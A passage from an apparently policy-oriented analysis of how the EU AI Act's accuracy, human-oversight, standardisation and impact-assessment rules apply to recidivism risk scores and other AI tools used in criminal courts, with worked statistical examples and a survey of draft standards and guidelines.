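Researchers comparing judges with risk scores first had to decide what counts as an error. Article 15 of the AI Act, which sets the accuracy requirement, leaves that decision open. Paragraph 1, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the levels of accuracy and "the relevant accuracy metrics", which are formulas that turn a set of right and wrong results into a single figure.

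The 2021 draft similarly required an appropriate level of accuracy in the light of the system's intended purpose. Lawmakers cut the reference to purpose from Article 15, but Article 8 still obliges providers to consider it when they meet any of the requirements. Lawmakers also added a paragraph requiring the Commission to encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Recital 74 links this task to EU law on measuring instruments, such as shop scales. The comparison is limited because an inspector can test scales with a known weight, but no defendant's true risk of reoffending is known.

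Article 15 does not set an accuracy metric or threshold, or define the outcome that a risk score should predict. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) broke Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and listed the technical risks behind them. Their list includes five specific kinds of attack on a system, such as tampering with its training data, but only one general entry for "insufficient accuracy". They conclude that lawmakers chose to leave the details of accuracy to technical standards.

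A recent American example shows why the metric matters. Michigan's prison authority planned to start testing a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels on 1 December 2026. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that the authority expects predictions of violence to become about 30% more accurate, but that its announcement did not explain how it calculated the figure. If the old system was right 70% of the time, the new one might be right 91% of the time, or it might make 30% fewer errors and be right only 79% of the time. The figure could also mean that the new system identifies 30% more of the prisoners who become violent, perhaps by also flagging many who don't. In the EU, Article 15(3) would oblige the provider to name its metric, which is an improvement, but the provider would still make the first choice of which metric is "relevant".

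### How a useless tool can score higher

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 defendants would reoffend if released. The tool in the running example is right about 70% of the reoffenders and 70% of the other 800. It flags 140 reoffenders and 240 others as high-risk, so only 37% of the 380 defendants it flags would reoffend. Its accuracy, in the usual statistical sense of the share of right answers, is 70%. A tool that called everyone low-risk would not distinguish between defendants at all, but it would be right about 800 of them and score 80%.

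The company could truthfully declare that its tool is 70% accurate, or that 90% of the people it rates as low-risk do not reoffend. The defence lawyer would rather point out that 63% of the defendants it flags would not have reoffended.

The problem gets worse as the predicted event gets rarer. Slobogin (2026), in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, points out that predicting no violence for anyone would be wrong only 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the group. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, describe a medical system that labels every patient healthy and is 99% accurate but catastrophically unsafe. A minimum accuracy figure in Article 15 could therefore have made matters worse. For example, a 75% threshold would have excluded the tool that finds 140 reoffenders and admitted the one that finds none.

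### Equal error rates or an equal meaning for every flag

Suppose the court uses the same tool for a second group of 1,000 defendants, 400 of whom would reoffend. The tool again correctly classifies 70% of the reoffenders and 70% of the others.

| | Group 1: 200 would reoffend | Group 2: 400 would reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 140 | 280 |
| Reoffenders missed | 60 | 120 |
| Others flagged | 240 | 180 |
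| Others not flagged | 560 | 420 |
| Total flagged | 380 | 460 |
| Share of flagged people who would reoffend | 37% | 61% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy of calling everyone low-risk | 80% | 60% |

The error rates are equal, but a "high" flag is less likely to be correct for people in group 1. A judge who treats every "high" alike will therefore detain them on much weaker grounds.

The company could try to make a flag equally likely to be correct in both groups. To reach 61% in group 1 while still finding 140 of the 200 reoffenders, the tool could wrongly flag only 90 of the 800 others, or about 11%. In group 2 it would still wrongly flag 30%. Someone who would not reoffend would then be nearly three times as likely to be flagged in group 2 as in group 1.

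This conflict follows from arithmetic, so better engineering cannot remove it as long as the tool makes some false flags. Let *p* be the share of a group who would reoffend, known as the base rate. Let *t* be the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, *f* the share of others whom it flags, and *v* the share of flagged people who would reoffend. The flagged reoffenders make up *tp* of the group and the other flagged people *f*(1 − *p*), so *v* = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Solving for *f* gives:

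*f* = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If two groups have the same *t* and the same *v* but different base rates, *f* must differ between them. The only exceptions are a tool whose flags are always right and one that never flags a reoffender. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2017. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites it, among other work, as support for the claim that satisfying several fairness criteria at once is nearly impossible.

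The result explains a dispute about COMPAS, the tool in the *Loomis* case. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that it was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people had received high scores about twice as often as white people. The company replied that a high score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both findings could be correct, because recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants. The two sides disagreed about whether the groups should have equal error rates or whether a score should mean the same for each group.

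A judge has to decide what follows from a flag and so has good reason to want flags to mean the same thing across groups. Defendants who would not reoffend have more reason to care about the rate of false flags. Nguyen and colleagues also discuss individual fairness, the idea that similar people should receive similar scores. They find support for both group and individual fairness in the US Supreme Court's case law, but the policies on risk tools that they examined omit individual fairness. Article 13 of the AI Act requires performance figures for particular groups "when appropriate", but no provision of the Act specifies which of those figures should be equal.

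### Searching a crowd for ten faces

Face recognition involves much lower base rates. Suppose a police camera scans 50,000 faces, ten of which belong to people on a watchlist. The system finds nine of the ten and raises one false alert for every 1,000 other people, or about 50 false alerts. Only nine of the 59 alerts, or 15%, are correct, yet the system has classified 99.9% of the faces correctly. A system that never raised an alert would classify 99.98% correctly, although it would find nobody on the watchlist.

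The best systems now do far better than this. The Metropolitan Police had ten false alerts from more than three million faces, or about one in 300,000. At that rate, a crowd of 50,000 would produce a false alert about once in six deployments. But the police set how closely a face must resemble a watchlist photograph before the system raises an alert, and the false-alert rate depends on that setting as well as on the software. A stricter setting produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people, so a declared false-alert rate is of little use without the setting and the share of wanted people found with it.

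Someone other than the developer also has to check its figures. Moore and colleagues report that many products for face recognition and DNA analysis have never been independently validated. Some DNA systems had been used in thousands of cases before independent studies found important flaws in them.

### Arrests in place of offences

Reoffending is harder to check than a face match, because no database records every offence. Developers use arrests, charges or convictions as a substitute. An arrest may be a mistake, and many offenders are never caught. Convictions filter out some mistaken arrests but miss even more offences.

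Studies also differ in what they count as reoffending. Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, reviewed 36 validation studies, which test a tool on people other than those used to develop it. All three studies of COMPAS counted arrests. Studies of another tool, the LSI-R, variously counted arrests, convictions and returns to prison. One study of an Ohio tool counted both new arrests and probation revocations, some of which were for breaking the conditions of probation. A defendant who was arrested but not convicted could therefore count as a reoffender in some studies but not in others.

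Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 40 out of 100 released defendants commit an offence. The police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 20 of the 40 offenders. In the second, they arrest 10. A tool that learns from arrests will rate the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although people there offend no more often. If the company then tests the tool against new arrests, the wrong rating will appear correct. The company could declare a good accuracy figure under Article 15 because the tool accurately predicts police activity.

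Other parts of the Act may help a little. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could affect fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For instance, high scores may lead to closer supervision, then more arrests, and then higher scores. However, this rule covers only systems that continue to learn after the provider has put them on the market, so it would not cover a table of points that the company derived once from old arrest records.

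Even with a perfect record of offences, someone would have to decide which offences to count. Moore and colleagues criticise tools that treat arrests for serious and minor crimes alike, and want a score to show "how much risk, and risk of what". Slobogin makes a similar point about American laws that allow detention only for a risk of violence. A score for "recidivism" does not measure that risk specifically, and even a score for violence may include minor assaults. The period also matters, because many tools predict behaviour over several years, while detention before trial may last only a few months. A score based on what defendants did over three years would exaggerate the risk that the judge has to assess.

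### How well sentencing tools predict

Most validation studies report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The tool in the worked example has an AUC of 0.70, which is fairly typical of real tools.

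Fazel and colleagues found AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75 in the 16 independent studies with more than 500 participants. The LSI-R, the tool with the most large studies, had a combined AUC of 0.64. The highest combined AUC was 0.73, for the US federal tool PCRA, but it came from only two studies. Slobogin also reports that very few risk assessment methods exceed 0.75. These tools do better than chance, and Fazel and colleagues cite earlier research that found such tools were usually more accurate than unaided human judgement.

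The evidence behind the figures is weaker than the total of nearly 600,000 participants might suggest. Small studies and studies co-written by a tool's developers tended to report higher AUCs. Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 large independent studies as having a high risk of bias. In ten, for example, researchers could usually see only one US state's records, so someone who moved to another state and reoffended there would be counted as not having reoffended. The review found no eligible validation study for two of the 11 tools.

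The AUC measures only whether a tool ranks people in the right order, but a judge also needs to know whether the predicted risks are accurate. Suppose a tool correctly gives three groups of defendants risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. If a programming error doubled every number, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but the judge would read 80% for people whose real risk is 40%. Calibration measures whether the predicted percentages match what happens. Only two of the 36 studies reported it, both for a tool that predicts sexual offences. In one, the tool predicted 90% more reoffenders than there were. The review also found that most studies did not report false positives, the people wrongly rated as high-risk, even though a sentencing tool can harm these people most directly.

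Some newer research also compares predicted risks with observed rates. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (2026) tested FoVOx, a tool that predicts violent crime by forensic psychiatric patients. Its AUC was 0.71 at two years, no better than that of many older tools, but the predicted percentages were close to the observed ones. Most patients had a predicted risk below 10%, and a substantial share of the violence came from these low-risk groups. This is expected when the groups are large, though a newspaper could easily report it as a failure of the tool. If 900 patients have a risk of 8% and 100 have a risk of 25%, about 72 of the 97 patients who commit a violent crime will come from the low-risk group, even though the predicted risks are accurate.

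A tool's accuracy figures can also go out of date. *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences*, the study that developed the OxMore tool, found that predictions become considerably less accurate if a model ignores the time a person has already spent without offending. Slobogin adds that changes in policing or in alternatives to prison can alter the base rate, so a tool that was well calibrated in one year may overestimate risk a few years later. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle, which seems to cover this, but it doesn't specify how often tools must be retested.

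A published validation may not describe the software that officials use. Fazel and colleagues cite OxRec, a tool that predicts reoffending, as an example of a better tool, with an AUC of 0.76 in an external validation of which Fazel was also the lead author. In February 2026, the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security reported that the Dutch probation service's version contained swapped formulas and had never predicted reoffending accurately. According to Privacy-Web's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, the service used OxRec about 44,000 times a year to advise prosecutors and judges, and the inspectorate calculated that about a quarter of its recommendations had misjudged the risk. NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reports that the tool often underestimated the risk.

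The probation service decided to pause OxRec. Its representative could not rule out that the errors had led to some people leaving prison too early or receiving longer sentences, but thought this very unlikely (DutchNews.nl, 2026). Researchers had separately warned the justice ministry in 2020 that the tool's use of postcodes could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling. A high AUC would not have revealed either problem. Somebody could have found the errors in the installed software by entering a few cases with known results. The postcode problem concerned whether two people with the same record should receive different scores because of where they live.

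### What accuracy means for a summary of a case file

A risk score can later be compared with an outcome, but a language model that summarises a case file for a judge produces text, for which there is no single right answer. Article 15 may not apply to such a system, because summarising could count either as help with interpreting the facts under point 8(a) of Annex III or as preparatory work that the Act exempts. If the system is high-risk, its provider must declare an accuracy metric for it.

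Hacker and colleagues warn that a translation can get most of the words right and still be incoherent. They recommend human evaluation, measures of similarity in meaning, and BLEU, which scores how closely a text's wording overlaps with a human translation. Overlap would be a poor guide to the accuracy of a legal summary. If the file records that "the witness did not identify the defendant" and the model omits "not", six of the seven words are still right, but the meaning is reversed.

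Checking each statement would be better, but the provider could still choose what to measure. Suppose a summary contains 50 statements, 49 of them true, and includes eight of the ten facts in the file that bear on detention. The provider could declare an accuracy of 98% for statements or 80% for relevant facts. The 98% would not reflect the omissions, even if one of the missing facts was that the defendant was in hospital on his court date. The second measure is more useful but harder to apply, because the prosecution and the defence may disagree about which facts are relevant.

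An average can also hide differences between types of case. A model might summarise short burglary files well and long fraud files badly. Schnitzer and colleagues found that Articles 9 to 15 do not explicitly address distribution shift, which occurs when a system processes material unlike the data used to develop it. A provider could test the model on each type of file and have lawyers from both sides mark the errors and omissions. Article 15 is broad enough to allow either this method or a simple word count.

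### The price of a wrongful detention

Even with a good metric and reliable data, somebody has to decide how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one offence. Suppose the court detains everyone the tool flags, and detention always prevents the offence. In group 1, the court stops 140 reoffenders and needlessly detains 240 people, which is worthwhile only if missing one reoffender is at least 1.7 times as bad as one needless detention. In group 2, it stops 280 reoffenders and needlessly detains 180 people, so 0.64 times as bad would be enough. Accuracy is 70% in both groups, so the judge could not tell from the figure in the instructions which of these trade-offs the court is making.

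The same reasoning gives a threshold for an individual. If a needless detention is *r* times as bad as a missed offence, the court should detain only when the risk exceeds *r*/(*r* + 1). The threshold is 50% if the two are equally bad, 80% if a needless detention is four times as bad, and 20% if a missed offence is four times as bad. The calculation leaves out a lot, including the seriousness of the offence, less severe measures such as regular reporting to the police, and the possibility that detention makes people more likely to offend later. It also requires a calibrated score, and most of the studies in Fazel and colleagues' review did not test calibration.

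In practice, the company may choose the threshold without mentioning it. If it labels a score of seven out of ten "high" and six "medium", judges may treat those labels as advice about whom to detain. The company has the weakest claim to make this choice, since it neither answers to voters nor hears the case. Slobogin argues that legislatures and courts must set the level of risk that justifies detention, as well as the kind of offence and the period, and that they have done this very poorly. On this view, an expert or a tool should estimate the risk, and the law should determine whether it is high enough.

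A judge might object that no fixed percentage can do justice to individual cases, because a 40% risk of shoplifting is not comparable with a 40% risk of murder. This is a good argument against using one percentage for all crimes, but a parliament could set different percentages for different offences and let judges depart from them if they give reasons. A more practical difficulty is that few politicians would want to say how many harmless people they are prepared to detain, even though every cut-off implies an answer.

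The choice also arises when two equally good models disagree. Castillo (2026) summarises a study which found that similarly accurate models can assess the same prisoner's risk differently, and proposes using the lower assessment in case of doubt. Two models with 70% accuracy could disagree about as many as 600 of 1,000 people, if they never made a mistake about the same person. If their errors were instead independent, and the court flagged only people whom both models flag, false flags in group 1 would fall from 240 to 72, while missed reoffenders would rise from 60 to 102. Real models that learn from the same records would share more errors, so both changes would be smaller. The proposal resembles the rule that doubt should benefit the accused, but it still accepts more missed reoffenders in exchange for fewer false flags, and a victims' group could reasonably ask who agreed to that trade-off.

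### The case for leaving the metric to context

Hacker and colleagues think Article 15 is based on a misunderstanding of how to evaluate AI. They would replace "accuracy" with "appropriate performance", measured in ways that suit the context. A doctor needs to know how many sick patients a test detects and how many healthy ones it wrongly flags, and the right balance between the two depends on the disease. A bank looking for fraud needs to know how many frauds the system catches and how many of its alerts are correct. For software that recommends films, the variety of the suggestions may matter more than whether people click on them.

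This argument is convincing, but Article 15 may already permit what they want. The article refers to "relevant accuracy metrics" in the plural, and the new paragraph on benchmarks mentions "any other relevant performance metrics", so a provider can already declare false positives and calibration. The amendment would mainly make it harder to declare only the share of correct answers.

Knowing that a tool will be used in detention hearings is not enough to choose a metric, because the people in the courtroom have different interests in the result. But it narrows the choice enough for a fairly specific rule. The rule could require the provider to state which recorded event the score predicts and over what period, how many people with each score experienced that event, and, for each group, how many of the people who did not experience it the tool flagged. These requirements would make no sense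 for a film recommender or a factory robot, which is a reason to put them somewhere other than Article 15.

Hacker and colleagues' own comparison with medicine supports a specific rule. EU law on medical devices requires a clinical evaluation and evidence that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, rather than relying on a simple accuracy rate. Article 15 does not require the company that sells the risk score to weigh its benefits against its risks.

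## Who decides what the terms require: standards, guidelines and the provider's own assessment

Article 14 requires that a judge be able to oversee a risk score "effectively", but a company cannot build software from that word alone. Several bodies work out what it requires before the tool reaches a court. A committee of European standards organisations writes a technical standard, and the European Commission decides whether to give it legal effect. The company then checks its own product and declares that it complies. The court must describe how its use of the tool may affect fundamental rights, and a supervisory authority can examine the tool later. As of December 2026, most of the texts meant to guide these decisions are still drafts.

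### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, the EU has regulated products by setting essential requirements in legislation and leaving the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission explains this division in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A harmonised standard is one that a recognised European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, that task falls to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021.

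Harmonised standards are voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to follow them. If a system follows one, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Suppose a standard requires a company to warn judges about automation bias and to test the warning on 20 users, and the company does both. An authority that considers this inadequate would have to prove that the tool violates Article 14 even though it follows the standard.

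The presumption begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, and it covers only the product. Whether the judge had good enough grounds to detain the defendant remains a question of criminal procedure and human rights law.

Before publishing the reference, the Commission checks the standard against criteria that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but it should not interpret legal requirements. A committee can meet both demands when a term is merely vague, for example by prescribing a repeatable test of whether users notice wrong outputs. This is harder when a term is ambiguous. For example, oversight could be "effective" compared with the tool alone or with the judge alone. The committee would interpret the law by choosing one of these readings, but otherwise the company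 can choose.

Another criterion is that standards should focus on the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the businesses involved. This suits a product like a kettle, whose safety depends little on where it is used. But oversight of a risk score also depends on the court's workload, which such a standard can hardly regulate.

### What the draft standards cover

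The main European standard for Articles 12 to 14 is EN 18229. JTC 21 first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document, and VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German technology association, still described it that way in February. The committee has since split the document. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed Part 1 on logging, Part 2 on transparency and Part 3 on human oversight, all under development.

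Part 3 matters most for the judge. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the draft in August, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) sets out the contents. The draft has clauses on identifying risk scenarios, the time a person has to react, and overloaded overseers. It sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions, and covers both awareness of automation bias and testing for it.

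Some of these clauses address gaps in Article 14. Corrêa and colleagues criticised Article 14 for leaving open how long an intervention should last, and the draft at least makes reaction time part of the provider's risk management. Laux and Ruschemeier doubted that standards bodies would prescribe tests of every oversight arrangement, so the clause on testing for automation bias may go further than they expected. For biometric identification, the draft includes mechanisms to keep reviewers independent, which suggests that JTC 21 understands "separately" in Article 14(5) as separately from each other.

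Some kinds of measure would protect the defendant better than others. Retrospective review might show in March that the tool had overestimated the risk posed by young burglary suspects since January, after some of them had already spent weeks in custody. From an alert, the judge could learn before the decision that a score is uncertain, but probably not that the clerk has entered another man's missed court date. Continuous monitoring would suit an administrator tracking the court's average scores. A standard that accepts all these measures leaves the first choice among them to the provider, as Article 14(3) already does.

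The draft has separate clauses for remote biometric identification but none for bail, sentencing or parole. In its project description, DIN calls the document "not specific to any particular sector". The May draft of Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) uses the same phrase about logging. Its only special clauses are also for biometric identification, and they cover records of the reference database, the input data and the people who reviewed a match.

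JTC 21 is dealing with accuracy in other standards. Portail Qualité lists a European draft on evaluating computer vision, which could help with face recognition, and international drafts on language processing and on measuring the performance of classification systems. The classification draft might help a company explain the difference between false positives and calibration. But a general standard cannot determine whether an arrest is an acceptable proxy for an offence, or whether three years is the right period to predict over when deciding on pre-trial detention.

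### Missed deadlines and a shortened procedure

In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards to be delivered by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's research service, CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. By 21 October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, EN 18286, and were still developing the rest. EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system, meaning the company's internal procedures and responsibilities. It does not determine how transparent or accurate a risk score must be. The Commission must still review the standard and publish its reference before compliance with it creates a presumption of conformity.

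In Germany, the public could comment on the oversight draft until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. The rules for Annex III systems apply just under 14 months later. By then, the committee has to finish the text, the Commission has to review it, and companies have to change their products.

The standards organisations shortened their procedure in October 2025 to save time. A draft normally goes through a public enquiry and then a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure under which the organisations skip the vote if the enquiry result is positive. JTC 21 then deals with the comments in the next version. CMS reports that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

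Suppose an association of defence lawyers commented in September 2026 that the draft standard on oversight ignores detention hearings. If the enquiry went well overall, companies could rely on the first edition while the lawyers waited for the second to cover those hearings. But delaying the standard would also be a problem, because until there is one, each company decides for itself what "effective" oversight means. An incomplete standard may be better than none, provided that nobody assumes it covers everything.

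### Should standards bodies settle questions of rights?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the Commission handles AI standards. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public cannot see the minutes or find out whom the experts represent. It relied on two Court of Justice judgments. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it recognised an overriding public interest in access to the finished texts.

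The complaint raises a problem of authority as well as openness. An engineer can measure how many harmless people a tool flags but has no special competence to decide how many are acceptable. In its reply, the European Commission calls standardisation "a private, independently operating activity, market driven and consensus-based". Industry consensus works well for the shape of a plug, because manufacturers and customers both want plugs that fit. But companies sell risk scores to courts, and a defendant's interests may be opposed to the court's.

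The Commission answers that turning law into technical specifications takes industrial expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It also denies that industry dominates. In a questionnaire that JTC 21 launched in March 2025, more than half of the experts belonged to civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and the European Parliament and the member states can formally object to a standard after the Commission has published its reference.

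The Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as proof that a provider meets the Act's quality management requirements. Its main reason was that the two define risk differently. In ISO management standards, risk generally means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas in the AI Act it means the probability and severity of harm. For example, insurance against lawsuits from people detained with the help of a company's product could reduce the company's risk in the first sense without making harm to those people less likely or less severe.

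The figure from the questionnaire is less reassuring, because a professor of machine learning and a police official fall in the same half as a human rights lawyer. The Commission holds no official statistics on whom the members represent, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The participants the Commission names include organisations for small businesses, consumers, trade unions and the environment, along with the children's rights group 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and Algorithm Audit. Some of these know a lot about discrimination, but none specialises in criminal defence.

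In a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman stressed that harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. She closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards and is working to involve civil society more, but she suggested ways to make the standards organisations more open.

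Her decision concerns whether the Commission did its own job properly, not whether a standards committee should decide how many mistakes a judge must catch. The Commission's best argument for leaving this to a committee is that a public authority makes the final decision, but that authority's power is limited. The Commission can reject a standard, but it says it may not interfere in the technical content if the procedure and the legal requirements are respected. A pass mark of 60% for noticing planted errors would look like technical content, but it would also determine how much protection the defendant gets.

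The objection is therefore weak for many clauses in EN 18229. JTC 21 seems well placed to specify what a log should record or how an override function should work. It has a much weaker claim to choose the pass mark or to decide whose understanding of a score counts. Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if suitable standards are missing, which would at least give the choice to a public body. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

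### Which systems the provider may assess itself

A provider must complete a conformity assessment before it puts a high-risk system on the market. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025), which proposes a method for verifying compliance, distinguishes internal assessments from third-party assessments. Article 43 of the Act determines which kind a provider may use, mainly according to where the system is listed in Annex III.

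| System | Annex III | Who makes the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Police search for a face in a crowd or database | Point 1(a) | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise an outside body |
| Emotion recognition in police interviews | Point 1(c) | Same |
| Lie detector | Point 6(b) | The provider |
| Tool that judges the reliability of evidence | Point 6(c) | The provider |
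| Reoffending score | Point 6(d) | The provider |
| System that drafts the reasoning of a judgment | Point 8(a) | The provider |

Until the Commission publishes references to harmonised standards that cover the requirements, a provider of a face recognition system needs an outside assessment unless common specifications exist. Afterwards, a provider that follows those standards can assess its own product. For systems that the police will use, the outside assessor is the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. For other biometric systems, it is usually a certification company.

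The risk score in the running example gets no outside assessment in either case. It is also not obvious why a system that infers a suspect's anger may need one when a system that infers whether he is lying does not. According to Recital 125, lawmakers limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers have experience mostly with product safety and the risks here are different. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to law enforcement and the courts.

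To assess itself, the company checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements and confirms that it developed the tool as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. If its own trial found that judges notice six of ten wrong scores, the company would have to decide whether that is "effective", even though it would lose the sale if it decided that it wasn't.

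There is a reasonable case for self-assessment where a requirement is definite, for example that the system records the time of every output. The company knows its product best, and it faces heavy fines if an authority later finds that the product does not comply. An outside body with no experience of reoffending scores might add little except paperwork. The case is much weaker where the company also chooses what the requirement means. Outsiders may have trouble correcting that choice, because tools under point 6 appear only in the closed part of the EU database.

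A check by someone else can also catch simple mistakes, such as the swapped formulas that a Dutch inspectorate reported in the probation service's version of OxRec.

### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, and applies to all high-risk systems listed in Annex III except those used in critical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 27*). Police forces and courts must therefore carry out this assessment. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces the duty's origins and proposes the main elements of a template.

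Article 27(1) lists six things that the assessment must contain. For the detention hearing, a court might complete it like this:

| Required content | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| The process in which the court will use the system | Judges see the score with the file at detention hearings |
| Period and frequency of use | Every working day, about three scores per judge |
| People and groups likely to be affected | Arrested suspects, many of them men under 25 |
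| Specific risks of harm to them | A wrong or misunderstood score contributes to needless detention |
| Human oversight measures | The judge decides and may disregard the score |
| Measures if the risks materialise | The defence can request a correction; the court can suspend the tool |

The table is useful because somebody has to fill in the third and fourth rows. Article 13 covers what the deployer needs to know, and Article 27 requires the deployer to consider the defendant. The court also knows things the company does not, such as how long court hearings last.

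However, the court could give all of these answers quickly and truthfully without finding out whether its judges ever notice a wrong score. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the court must give up the tool. The court has to send the results to the market surveillance authority, but it does not need the authority's approval.

Another weakness is that deployers can copy assessments. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* explains that a deployer may in similar cases rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. Suppose one court allows 30 minutes for each hearing and another allows ten. The provider could offer both courts the same assessment, in which the judge reviews every score, although that review is likely to be much less careful in the second court. The deployer must update the assessment when a relevant element changes, so it would at least have to notice the difference.

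ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, wants the Commission to make these assessments more demanding. It recommends that the people who write them have expertise in fundamental rights, or get help from someone with it, and that they use benchmarks from human rights standards. It also asks the Commission to emphasise that the main aim is to prevent violations. On that view, a court that identified a serious risk of needless detention would have to do more than record it.

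The Commission published a draft template for the assessments required by Article 27 in November 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The template follows the six elements of Article 27(1), and deployers will have to use it once it is final. People can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The duty to carry out assessments applies from 2 December 2027, so the Commission still has time to add questions for particular fields. For example, it could ask courts how many minutes a judge has for each case and how the defence can test the score.

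### Guidelines from the Commission and from Spain

The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 help providers and deployers work out whether a system is high-risk, but do not explain how to make a high-risk system comply. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft covers only classification, and that the Commission had been due to publish it by 2 February.

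Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's statement that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Article 14, however, is about the judge's involvement. A court can learn from the guidelines that it needs an overseer, but they leave open how much involvement is enough and what the overseer has to achieve.

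The guidelines still appear to be a draft in early December 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. It adds that the guidelines are not law, but that supervisory authorities will start from them, so a provider that disagrees should record its reasons. Article 96 also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, but sets no deadline. Those had not been published by May, and none seem to have appeared since. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it might issue guidance to fill the gap left by the late standards.

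Spain's AI supervisory agency has already produced a guide to human oversight (AESIA, 2025). The agency developed it from a pilot programme with companies and last revised it on 10 December 2025. The guide goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, suggests measures for each, and ends with a questionnaire that companies can use to assess themselves. It is not binding, and the agency intends to update it as the standards develop.

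The guide helpfully distinguishes human participation in every decision from control over how the system operates and command over whether to use it at all. It says that participation in every decision is often impossible or undesirable. Where people can exercise less oversight, it calls for more demanding checks and governance. In the detention hearing, a judge participates in each decision by seeing the score. But seeing three scores a day does not give the judge control over how the system operates, and both the judge and the defendant may have had no say in buying the tool.

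AESIA also lists "forced error" among the ways to keep overseers aware of automation bias. This would mean planting wrong outputs to see whether people notice them, much like the closed-case test suggested by Langer and colleagues' approach. It is more concrete than anything in Article 14. A court could safely plant errors in closed files, but not in a live hearing, where an error might send someone to jail.

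The guide's two running examples are an insulin pump and a system that grants financial aid. In one insulin pump scenario, a faulty sensor leads the system to propose the wrong dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient injects it. A doctor could have checked the dose by taking another blood sample, but a judge has no comparable way to check whether someone will commit a burglary next month, so advice that works for the pump may not work in court.

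### How providers and deployers judge the risks themselves

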